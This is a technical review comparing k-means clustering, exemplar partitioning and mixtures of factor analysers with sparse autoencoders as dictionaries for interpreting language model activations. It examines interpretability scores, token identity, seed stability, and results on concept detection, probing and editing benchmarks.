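Shafran and colleagues measured how much of an activation's reconstruction people or a language model could make sense of. They wrote the reconstruction as a sum of vectors, $\hat{x} = \sum_i v_i$, labelled each vector as interpretable or not, and calculated

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \|v_i\|}{\sum_i \|v_i\|} ,$$

where $I$ is the set of interpretable vectors and $\|v_i\|$ is the length of a vector. For each method, they applied this interpretability fraction to 50 activations from the Pile, a large collection of text. The average was 0.96 for mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) with 8,000 regions and 0.29 for public SAEs.

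An MFA reconstruction has only two vectors, the centre of a region and a local correction, while an SAE reconstruction has one for every active latent. The MFA score for a single activation can therefore take only four values, depending on which of the two vectors count as interpretable. The MFA average is 0.96, with a reported spread of 0.2. If this spread is a standard deviation, it is about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, since $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.04} \approx 0.196$. Most activations probably scored 1 and a few close to 0.

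Adding up lengths also penalizes SAEs for having many small terms. Suppose one relevant latent contributes a vector of length 6 and 64 irrelevant ones contribute vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The interpretability fraction is 6/70, or 9%, but the relevant latent accounts for 36% of the reconstruction's squared length.

The centre of an MFA region has another advantage because its length includes the vector shared by all the activations. An SAE can put much of that vector into its decoder bias, which the formula leaves out. The centre may therefore dominate the MFA score partly because of this shared vector, which doesn't distinguish one region from another.

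Shafran and colleagues also judged the vectors in different ways. They judged each MFA centre against a description based on passages that were highly probable under the centre's region. The local correction did not have to fit a written description. Instead, graduate students compared the activation's ten nearest neighbours within the region with the ten farthest points. They counted the correction as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the distant points.

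For SAE latents, a language model judged whether a description from Neuronpedia was relevant to the activation. The criterion in the prompt was that a latent be "semantically relevant to this specific token". A latent that tracked the style of the text or helped to predict the next word might fail this test even if its function was clear. The model's judgments agreed fairly well with 100 labels from graduate students (Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This agreement supports the model's judgments of relevance but doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

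Neuronpedia's descriptions are automatic summaries of the examples that activate each latent most strongly, and some are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect labels among the latents that were most useful for classifying text. Even an accurate summary of the strongest examples may not fit a token that activates the latent only weakly. The score of 0.29 therefore depends on the quality of both the latents and their labels.

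Despite these problems, the MFA average could hardly have reached 0.96 unless the descriptions of the centres nearly always fitted. The test also has an advantage over the decoy test, because Shafran and colleagues apparently didn't select activations for being close to a centre. For plain k-means, which has one vector per activation, the average would be the share of tokens whose cluster description fits.

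A better comparison would use the same procedure to describe centroids and latents, and the same judge to assess the descriptions. It would also include descriptions of inactive latents and unrelated clusters, to show how often the judge accepts a description that should not fit. Reporting the fraction for only the SAE's two largest terms would show how much of the gap comes from its many weak terms.

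### No standard score for clusters yet

Nobody seems to have published a standard automated interpretability score for k-means clusters, whether from detection or from fuzzing, a variant in which the judge decides whether the explanation fits a particular marked token. The closest work is Rumbelow's evaluation of exemplar partitioning on several SAEBench tests, but the published results don't include automated interpretability.

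SAEBench's detection test would have to sample passages differently to work on clusters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the usual sample for a latent as 12 passages around its highest activations, 7 drawn with probability proportional to activation strength, and 10 drawn at random. Each passage is 21 tokens long, and the judge sees fourteen of them. For a cluster, the 12 could be the passages closest to the centroid, and the 7 could be random members of the cluster.

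The size of the dictionary would affect the score, however. If tokens fell into 64 equally common clusters independently, a random passage of 21 tokens would contain a member of a given cluster with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{21} \approx 0.28 .$$

Nearly three of the ten random passages would then be positive examples. A judge who always answered "no" would score about 0.51 on average, compared with 0.71 for 2,048 clusters. Computing the judge's accuracy separately on positive and negative passages and then averaging the two would fix this, since always answering "no" would score 0.5 at any dictionary size.

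Fuzzing is probably better than detection for comparing clusters with latents. It tests one token at a time, so the number of members in a passage matters less. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, its scores also correlated more strongly with human intruder scores (0.69, compared with 0.50 for detection). In any test, the judge should see both members from every decile and difficult negative examples.

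Explaining and scoring clusters and latents is fairly cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports explaining 540 latents and scoring them with detection and fuzzing for about $50. Each score used 100 examples, half spread across the activation deciles. At that price, doing the same for all 2,048 clusters at the last level of the Qwen tree would cost about $190, and a sample of 500 matched SAE latents would add less than $50.

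## What clusters pick out, and how far they overlap with SAE latents

The judge in the decoy test could recognise many clusters because all their passages marked the same word. Clusters may mostly record token identity, meaning which vocabulary item is at a position. Anyone can see that from the text without looking inside the model, so a dictionary that recovered nothing else would be of little use.

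### Measuring token identity

Under the strict token-identity hypothesis, an activation's cluster label $C$ depends only on the token $T$ at that position. Different tokens may share a cluster. For example, if "dog" and "cat" always fall into the same one, the label still carries no information about context.

Mutual information measures how much the token reveals about the label:

$$I(C;T) = \sum_{c,t} p(c,t) \log_2 \frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)} = H(C) - H(C \mid T) .$$

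$H(C)$ is the entropy of the labels in bits, and $H(C \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the token. Under the strict hypothesis, $H(C \mid T)$ is 0, so the ratio $I(C;T)/H(C)$ is 1. The ratio is 0 if labels and tokens are unrelated.

Take 100 activations in three clusters:

| Token | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
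| dog | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The labels have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The token determines the label for "dog" and "cat", but "in" could belong to either of two equally likely clusters, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Since half the activations are "in", $H(C \mid T)$ is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. The token therefore accounts for two-thirds of the information in the label, and the remaining third must come from context.

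A related quantity, $H(T \mid C)$, measures how many different tokens a cluster mixes and is easy to confuse with $H(C \mid T)$. Something other than the token decides whether an "in" goes to cluster 1 or cluster 2, even though cluster 1 contains only "in" and looks like pure token identity. The token fully determines membership in cluster 3, which looks more abstract because it mixes tokens.

A second measure is the variance explained by the table of token averages suggested earlier as a splicing baseline. To match a k-means dictionary of size $N$, the table has separate averages for the $N-1$ most common tokens and one average for all the others. The table divides activations into $N$ groups, and the best k-means solution has the lowest squared error of any such division, so it must explain at least as much variance as the table on the data used to fit both. A k-means score of 75% is therefore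 much less impressive if token averages already explain 70% of the variance.

Averaging over each combination of token and cluster would then show what the cluster labels add. Any improvement over token averages on new text would come from context. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for k-means on a language model. Practical tests can't replace it, because word counts alone can do well. In Rumbelow's concept-detection comparison, a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.931 and exemplar partitioning (EP) scored 0.937.

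### Measurements on earlier models

The most direct measurement of what clusters pick out is in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019). Voita and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in hidden words and translating. At each layer, they collected activations for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, ran k-means with 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between the cluster label and the input token.

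In the next-word model, it fell from the lowest layer to the highest, and in the translation model it fell less sharply. In the model that filled in hidden words, it fell at first and then recovered over the top two layers, where the model has to produce the token itself.

There were ten clusters for every token, so a shortage of clusters can't explain the fall. But estimates of this kind are too high because they count chance matches between tokens and clusters as information. With five million activations spread over ten million possible combinations of token and cluster, unrelated labels would still score roughly 1.4 bits out of a maximum of about 10. Shuffling the tokens and recomputing the score would measure this error. The error is larger when the true relationship is weaker, so the real fall was probably somewhat steeper than the measured one.

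A late-layer cluster that carries less information about the current token isn't necessarily more abstract, since it might track the word the model is about to predict. Voita and colleagues found that information about the next token rose through the layers of the next-word model while information about the current one fell. *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2024) applies the same technique to the output token, with 2,000 k-means clusters and 6.94 million tokens. A thorough test of token identity should include both the current and the next token.

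In *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) ran spherical k-means, which compares the directions of activations and ignores their length, on the last three layers of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With 500 clusters on Wikipedia text, the BERT clusters separated different senses of the same word, which the token alone could not have done. "Land" as a verb was grouped with "arrived" and "sailed", and "land" as property with "acres" and "estate". "Metal" the element and "metal" the music genre were also in different clusters.

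RoBERTa's clusters were more lexical. One contained only "game", "games" and "Game", and another only "ago". On average, 25 to 50 of its 500 clusters had too few distinct words for a coherence score. The proportions don't apply to ordinary k-means dictionaries, because Thompson and Mimno removed every word that occurred in more than 25% of documents. Words such as "in" and "the" make up much of any text and are the most likely to have their own clusters.

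### Clusters in Qwen

The k-means tree on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept the common words. At its first level, with $N$ = 64, the researcher who built it identified clusters of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. For most words, the token alone determines the part of speech, though some, such as "run", can be a noun or a verb.

At the last level, with $N$ = 2,048, several clusters contained only the word "in". One held "in" after a verb, another "in" in medical text, and a third "in" at the start of a sentence. All three descended from the same first-level cluster. They correspond to the first two columns of the worked table because each contains a single token, but context determines which cluster an occurrence belongs to. Other clusters at this level covered "was" and "were", "by", "to", and verbs for building or inaugurating something.

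K-means is likely to split "in" into several clusters by context because the word is so common. It makes up roughly 2% of the words in English text, enough to fill about 40 clusters of average size when $N$ is 2,048. K-means reduces total squared error, and splitting a very common word by context can reduce that error more than separating two rare words with very different meanings. The same dictionary can therefore have several clusters for one common token while grouping several rare tokens into one cluster.

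We can use Zipf's law to estimate how many tokens are common enough to fill one of $N$ equally common clusters. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the $r$-th most common has a frequency of about $1/(11.4\,r)$, which exceeds $1/N$ if $r$ is below $N/11.4$. For $N$ = 2,048, about 180 tokens are common enough, and together they make up half of all text. If the clusters separated tokens wherever they could, about half of them would each contain occurrences of only one token. This share would be 44% for $N$ = 1,000, 63% for 8,000 and 75% for 32,000.

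### Narrow and broad regions

Shafran and colleagues examined how the contents of regions in their mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) change with $N$. They labelled a region narrow if it followed one lexical pattern, such as the word "in" in various contexts, and broad if it covered a theme, such as films or emotions.

GPT-5-mini labeled each region after seeing 25 passages with a high probability under it. Under the guide for human annotators, a region was narrow if its passages had the same token throughout or all followed nearly the same template, and broad if they had a range of tokens within a theme. Annotators could also answer that there was no theme. They and the model rarely did, and Shafran and colleagues left those cases out of the results.

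Three people without expert training annotated 29 regions to check the labels, and they agreed with one another and with the model every time. With only 29 regions, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%, but the distinction was evidently easy to apply. It is unclear how many regions the main result is based on. The paper reports 250 from every MFA and 600 in total, but 250 from each of the 12 MFAs would be 3,000.

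In Gemma-2-2B, the share of narrow regions grew as $N$ rose from 1,000 to 32,000. It also grew in Llama-3.1-8B, but most regions there were still broad at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues plot these shares without giving exact numbers. They conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token type and Llama's more by meaning, and suggest that differences in normalisation and attention may contribute.

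Gemma shifts in the direction the Zipf estimate predicts. Llama's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that clusters separate tokens wherever they can, since about 75% of clusters should then be narrow at $N$ = 32,000. Either a few very large regions hold the common words, or context distributes those words among many thematic regions. Counting every region equally can't distinguish these possibilities. Weighting each region by its number of tokens would help, because a few narrow regions could cover much of the text.

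The labels also don't test the strict hypothesis, because they describe the mix of tokens within a region, $H(T \mid C)$. A broad region for film genres might contain every occurrence of "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", and the token would then still determine the region. But a narrow region may be one of several for the same token.

Narrow regions also contain variation that k-means would discard. One narrow region in Gemma holds the word "developing", and its local directions separate developing symptoms, developing countries and drug development. K-means could separate these uses only by giving each its own cluster.

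Broad themes often span several regions. For 670 regions from the MFAs with $N$ = 8,000, GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the three nearest regions shared the main region's theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36% and all three in 20%, or 39% of neighbours overall. In Llama, for instance, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a neighbourhood of emotions. A concept that a person would name may therefore correspond to a group of clusters. Having GPT-5-mini also judge three random regions would show how much of the 39% depends on proximity.

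### Token detectors among SAE latents

Many SAE latents, like many clusters, follow single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied a public SAE for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35% to 45% of its latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. When they fed the model each vocabulary item by itself, after the beginning-of-text marker, 76% of the latents at layer 8 responded to at least one item.

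The SAE's first 21 latents were also described by hand. Nine responded to a single token, including "recipe", "told" and "in". Four more each responded to a set of tokens, such as numbers or "weeks", "months" and "years". Most of the others involved pairs of tokens or wider context, and two were marked as unclear. The sample is small, but it looks much like the Qwen clusters, with one unit dedicated to "in" and others to groups of related words.

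Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data. A few short sequences occur far more often than any others, so an SAE can reduce its total error by memorizing them. The argument also applies to k-means, which minimizes the same kind of error. In larger SAEs, each latent responded to fewer tokens, much as Gemma's regions became narrower at higher $N$.

To fix this, they gave the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token, so that the latents only had to account for the rest of the activation. Each vector starts as the activation for its token without any context. This is close to the baseline of token averages, except that training adjusts the vectors to work best in combination with the latents. SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active latents.

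In Pythia-1.4B, the table reduced the extra loss from replacing activations with their reconstructions by 41% at layer 12, 32% at layer 16 and 22% at layer 20. This decline would be expected if activations at later layers depend less on the current token. The SAEs had trained on only 70 million tokens, so the exact figures may not hold for better SAEs.

Other work finds the same change with depth. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) measures the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A latent that responds to one token has low entropy, and one that responds to many has high entropy. In the trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer.

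In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents were abstract, using 1,000 sampled at random from a 65,536-latent SAE trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a stable concept and no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain them. Only 17.2% passed. The rest weren't all token detectors, since a latent with no clear pattern would also fail.

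The share doubled to 34.8% when Wang and colleagues averaged the activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens before training the SAE. Averaging reduces the contribution of any one token and keeps what the passage has in common. Adding the same step before k-means would be easy and would show whether clusters follow tokens because of the method or because of its input.

### Does it depend on the size of the model?

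Engels suspected that token-level features, which suit k-means, are mainly a trait of small models. The MFA results seem to fit this, since the regions were narrower in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma than in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. But the two models also differ in architecture, vocabulary and training data, so size may not explain the difference.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is nearly as large as Llama and still has k-means clusters for single words, which doesn't support the idea that clusters stop following words in larger models. These clusters divide "in" by context, so the token alone doesn't determine the cluster. A few hand-picked clusters can't show whether single-word clusters are more common than other kinds.

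Results for SAE latents don't show a simple trend with size either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the latents that ranked highest in a search for reasoning features. Depending on the model, layer and data, between 30% and 78% of them had activations highly concentrated on a few tokens. The average concentration ranged from 0.402 in a layer of Gemma-3-4B to 0.714 in a layer of the larger Gemma-3-12B. Part of this gap is due to the different data sets used, and the latents are not a random sample. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that token-level latents disappear in larger models.

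Depth has better support than size as an explanation, because several of these studies compare layers within the same model. The Pythia models would allow a cleaner test of size, since they share a vocabulary and training data. Someone could run k-means with the same $N$ at the same relative depth in each model and compute $I(C;T)/H(C)$. If the conjecture is right, the ratio should fall as model size increases.

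### Matching regions to SAE latents

Clusters and latents may follow similar kinds of things without picking out the same ones. Rumbelow compared EP with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each EP region, she ranked several hundred thousand tokens by the cosine similarity between their activations and the region's direction. For each latent, she ranked them by the latent's value. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of up to 100 top tokens in the two rankings, their overlap is

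$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|} .$$

With 100 tokens in each set, an $F_1$ of 0.34 means that 34 are the same. Rumbelow found the best-matching latent for each region and called a match strong if $F_1$ exceeded 0.5. These are the results when the mean of a region's members supplies its direction:

| Regions | Mean F1 of best match | Regions with a strong match | SAE latents with a strong match |
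|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 0.335 | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| 325 | 0.316 | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| 1,193 | 0.311 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 5,129 | 0.300 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20,295 | 0.295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |

Using exemplars instead of means gave the highest average, 0.340, with 203 regions. At best, about one region in five had a strong counterpart among the latents, and at most 6.7% of latents had one among the regions. Regions matched best with the coarsest dictionary tested, so an even coarser one might match them better.

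The low percentages for latents partly reflect dictionary size, since 203 regions can't resemble thousands of different latents. But size can't explain the 6.7%, because that dictionary had more regions than the SAE had latents. About 2,200 of its regions strongly matched just 1,091 latents, so on average at least two regions corresponded to each matched latent. In the dictionary with 203 regions, 40 regions matched 39 latents. We would expect this difference if finer clustering splits a heavy feature according to the lighter features that accompany it.

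The $F_1$ score can also miss agreement on common tokens. If a region and a latent both detect "in", which occurs 8,000 times in the sample, but rank its occurrences independently, their two lists of 100 would share only one or two tokens, for an $F_1$ of about 0.01. For a word that occurs 120 times, two such detectors would share about 83 tokens and count as a strong match. Rumbelow therefore warns that a low score doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

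The comparison also ranks tokens by direction and ignores which region they belong to, so it may match a direction to a latent even if EP would assign many of the shared tokens to other regions. Mutual information between region labels and active latents would test the regions themselves. The $F_1$ between two SAEs trained with different random seeds would also be a useful reference point, because even two runs of the same method don't find all the same latents.

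### Stability across random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Top-k SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity.

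The share can be much higher in a smaller model with a smaller dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-64 SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7. The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

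The stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and the unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of the unstable latents and 11.3% of the stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. The unstable latents therefore tended to follow spelling, capitals or punctuation. Many stable latents also tracked token identity, responding to single words or groups of synonyms.

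Unstable latents mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing a set of stable latents from the reconstruction raised the loss much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The individual unstable directions changed from one seed to the next, but together they spanned much the same subspace, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this as different choices of axes for the same part of the activation space.

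EP has no random weights, but the order of the data plays a similar role. To predict which regions would recur in the earlier comparison of five orders, Rumbelow used a statistic calculated from a single dictionary:

$$D_i = \log_{10}\big(n_i\, c_i^2\big) ,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of activations in region $i$ and $c_i$ is the length of their average after scaling each to length 1. If all members point the same way, $c_i$ is 1. The rank correlation between $D_i$ and stability was about 0.68. The number of members alone gave 0.62 to 0.65, so most of the predictive power comes from how common a region is. Frequency is thus associated with stability in both methods.

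With about 4,900 regions, the average similarity between a region and its counterparts was 0.73, so probably somewhat more than half of the regions would pass the SAE threshold of 0.7. That is roughly comparable to the GPT-2 SAEs and far above the 30% for Llama. However, we can't rank the methods from these figures, because Rumbelow paired region means one to one after centring the activations, and used a different model and a smaller dictionary. She also used the same centre and distance threshold in every run, which removes one source of variation.

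There seems to be no figure for how consistently plain k-means finds the same clusters in language model activations from different starting centroids. Where activations vary continuously, many ways of dividing them have almost the same squared error, so the starting centroids could greatly affect which clusters it finds. Running k-means several times on the same activations and matching the final centroids would show which clusters recur. Clusters around common tokens would probably be among the most stable, so the test should also report each cluster's token entropy.

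## Concept detection, probing and steering

A region that matches no SAE latent can still be useful for tasks such as detecting a topic or steering a model towards it. Most practical tests of clusters use exemplar partitioning (EP) or mixtures of factor analysers (MFAs) rather than plain k-means. Most also use labelled examples to choose which region or latent to test, so they measure whether a dictionary contains something useful, not whether anyone could find it without labels.

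### Detecting named concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for detecting a named concept in a text. Each concept is a short description, such as "biographical information about a person". For each of 500 concepts, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that express it, and the model under study, here the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, wrote ordinary texts for comparison. Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts, half of them with the concept. Some test texts without the concept are made deliberately hard by using a related word in a different sense.

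Rumbelow tested EP on the layer 20 version of this benchmark, using the same selection rule as Wu and colleagues' stronger SAE baseline:

1. Give each text a score for every region or latent, which is the highest score of any token in the text. For an SAE, a token's score is the latent's value. For EP, it is the cosine similarity between the activation and the region's direction.
2. Compute the AUROC of each region or latent on the training texts. This is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
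3. Keep the region or latent with the highest AUROC, and use it alone on the test texts.

These are the averages over the 500 concepts:

| Method | N | Use of the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | – | fits a direction | 0.946 |
| EP, region means | 5,796 | picks a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | – | fits weights to word counts | 0.931 |
| SAE, best latent | 16,384 | picks a latent | 0.911 |
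| EP, exemplars | 5,796 | picks a region | 0.832 |
| SAE, pre-paired latent | 16,384 | none | 0.755 |

The pre-paired latent is the one whose description became the concept. Wu and colleagues took all 500 concepts from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, which should favour the SAE. But searching for the best latent raised the score by 0.156, so many descriptions must fit another latent better than their own. Wu and colleagues also attribute the SAE's poor performance partly to the descriptions. The score of 0.911 is therefore a better guide to what the SAE can detect.

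EP's lead of 0.026 over that score is not clear evidence for clustering. EP's detector does not use which region a token belongs to, only the direction of the region's mean. It also has a finer scale than an SAE latent, whose value is exactly zero on most tokens. If a latent is active in 82% of the texts with the concept and in none of the others, all the texts where it is zero tie, and the AUROC is 0.82 + 0.18/2 = 0.91. Cosine similarity would still rank those texts. Scoring tokens by their cosine similarity to the latent's direction would remove this difference in scale.

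The SAE was at a further disadvantage because it was trained on the base model's activations, while the benchmark uses the instruction-tuned model. EP's 0.937 is also the best of ten results, since five dictionary sizes were each tested with means and with exemplars. Four of the five dictionaries beat the SAE with means, but only one did with exemplars.

Building EP took about a thousandth as many tokens as training the Gemma Scope SAE, but SAEs may not need that much text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that many SAEBench scores came close to their 500-million-token values well before training reached that point, although individual latents continued to become more reproducible.

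### What word counts can do

The bag-of-words classifier uses only the word counts of a text, not activations. It scored 0.006 less than EP and 0.020 more than the best SAE latent, so most of these concepts are detectable from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic descriptions tend to cover token-level concepts and miss more abstract ones. A dictionary that encoded little besides token identity could therefore do well on this benchmark.

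The classifier may also detect which model wrote the text, because GPT-4o mini wrote all the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote all those without it. The two sets also respond to different mixes of prose, code and mathematics prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers based on word counts exploit statistical biases in generated text, and activations probably reflect the same biases.

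The smallest EP dictionary's result suggests that such clues matter. It scored 0.889 with only 226 regions for 500 concepts, so many concepts must have shared a detector. Shared detectors are unlikely to score that high unless the concepts overlap heavily or the texts that express them have something else in common, such as their author.

The ranking also depends on the concepts. Word counts scored 0.909 on the concepts from layer 10 and 0.931 on those from layer 20, although the classifier doesn't use the model's layers. The best SAE latent scored 0.924 and 0.911, respectively. Over all four combinations of model and layer that Wu and colleagues tested, word counts scored 0.914 and the SAE scored 0.917. Rumbelow ran EP only on the combination where the SAE trailed word counts by the most, so EP's lead over the SAE might be smaller on the others.

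Word counts do much worse when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so about 1% of the texts contained it, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At layer 20, the F1 of word counts fell from 0.90 to 0.56. DiffMean, which uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, fell only from 0.93 to 0.79. The pre-paired SAE latent fell from 0.78 to 0.32. Activations therefore contain useful information that word counts miss. Testing EP on rare concepts would show how much of that information it captures.

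The bag of words and EP aren't strictly comparable, because the bag of words combines many words with fitted weights while EP uses only one direction. A direct test of token identity would apply the same selection rule to the average activation of each vocabulary item. If the best token average also scored about 0.93, EP's regions would add almost nothing on this benchmark.

Rumbelow also used region membership for a detection task. Other researchers had trained 21 models to hide a secret word. Rumbelow looked for regions that a trained model's activations reached and the base model's did not, then ranked vocabulary items by how similar their embeddings were to each new region's mean. In 17 models, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four items, but Rumbelow knew the word when choosing those regions. A rule that checked only the two regions with the largest increase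 in use found the word in 13 models. The comparison did not include an SAE.

### Predicting labels from region counts

SAEBench's sparse probing test is closer to a test of k-means than AxBench is, because it uses EP's region labels rather than its directions. In the SAEBench test, a linear classifier predicts a property of a text, such as its topic, its language or the profession of the person it describes. The test has 35 yes-or-no tasks, each with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The classifier takes as input one vector per text, averaged over the tokens. For EP, that vector lists the share of the text's tokens in each region.

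The classifier can use every coordinate of the vector or only the few whose averages differ most between the two classes. Rumbelow reports these accuracies at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with regions assigned by nearest exemplar:

| Coordinates used | EP, N = 203 | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.708 | 0.780 |
| All | 0.786 | 0.959 |

With one coordinate, EP nearly matches the raw activations, which are a weak baseline because single activation coordinates are rarely interpretable. EP reached only 0.661 with 5,129 regions, whereas Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs significantly outperformed the corresponding baseline of 0.65 at the same layer. Individual regions therefore seem to isolate these properties less well than individual latents do, which is the opposite of the AxBench result.

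*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) gives some indication of what limits EP. Its SAE chooses latents by projecting a transformed activation onto unit-length directions, much as EP compares centred activations with its exemplars, but it keeps between 40 and 640 latents per token. It outperformed both standard SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench's probing tasks, so matching activations to unit-length directions is probably not what limits EP. A more likely cause is that EP keeps only one region per token.

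EP improves with more regions when the classifier uses all the coordinates. With 203 regions, it reached 82% of the raw activations' accuracy. This rose to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295, where its accuracy was about 0.868.

These percentages overstate how well EP does, because guessing already gets about half the answers right if the classes are balanced. EP kept about 62% of the raw activations' advantage over a guessing baseline of 0.5 with 203 regions, and 80% with 20,295. Even with the largest dictionary, EP's error rate was 13.2%, more than three times the 4.1% for raw activations.

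A histogram of regions may still give the classifier little more information than a histogram of words would. The tasks include identifying languages and programming languages, which are easy to recognise from their vocabulary. Rumbelow does not report a word-count baseline for this test or the accuracy of a probe on all of an SAE's latents.

### Changing one fact and keeping the others

Detection and probing only read information from an activation. RAVEL tests whether editing an activation can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for example making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French.

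In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a learned mask selects which latents to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the decoded result replaces the original activation. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. A supervised method reached 0.87.

EP did worse on this test than no edit at all. With 203 regions and region means as directions, it scored 0.060 for cause and 0.492 for isolation, an average of 0.276. Using exemplars as directions instead gave an average of 0.290. Leaving the activation unchanged would score about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, an average of about 0.5. Much of the damage probably comes from replacing the activation with a poor reconstruction, since the test doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

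Better reconstruction alone wouldn't solve the problem, because the code has no separate entry for the country. Copying Tokyo's code to Paris changes only the amplitude if the two cities share a region, and otherwise brings along everything Tokyo's region represents. SAEs also tend to do better on this test when more latents are active, with the best results above an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into the same latent, and EP's single region is the extreme case.

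Shafran and colleagues got much better results from clusters using another version of RAVEL, from a benchmark called MIB. They also tested multiple-choice questions, where the edit has to change which answer position the model selects. A learned mask again chose which parts of the code to swap. Besides the full MFA and its centres alone, whose scores came up earlier, they tried a single factor analyser, which has local directions but only one region. The table gives the accuracies for Gemma-2-2B in per cent:

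| Variable | SAE | Full MFA | Centres only | Single factor analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | same as MFA |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | same as MFA |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | same as MFA |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 35.0 |

The MFA also beat the SAE on all four variables in Llama-3.1-8B, by 5 to 11 points. But the MFAs in this test were smaller and less general than the ones Shafran and colleagues used elsewhere. They had 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and they were trained on the benchmark's own training examples, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text.

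Clustering wasn't necessary for the RAVEL result, since the single factor analyser, which has no clusters, did equally well. The lead over SAEs more likely comes from fitting the dictionary to the benchmark's own prompts. Centres also work, perhaps because a few dozen regions fitted to prompts about cities can line up with continents and languages, but ten or twenty directions shared by all the prompts work too. Training an SAE on the same prompts would show how much the training data contributed.

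Which method leads also depends on the layer. The table gives each method's best results, which for the MFA includes choosing the best dictionary size and number of directions. At layer 8 of Gemma, the SAE was well ahead on continent (66.7% to 56.0%) and country (52.8% to 41.2%).

The MFA's performance on the answer position depended on both its local directions and its separate regions. In Llama, the single factor analyser also scored about 35%, compared with 70.5% for the full MFA. This would make sense if the answer position shifted activations in different directions in different regions, and 25 or 50 shared directions couldn't cover them all.

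However, principal component analysis (PCA) also uses one set of directions for every prompt, and it nearly matched the MFA on Gemma, with a score of 77.9%, and beat it on Llama, with 74.3%. PCA probably had many more directions to choose from than the single factor analyser. Regions may therefore be one way to make up for having few directions, rather than something the task requires.

### Moving towards a centre or adding a direction

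Steering changes an activation to push the model's output towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues moved an activation $x$ part of the way towards an MFA centre $\mu$:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\mu = x + \alpha(\mu - x) .$$

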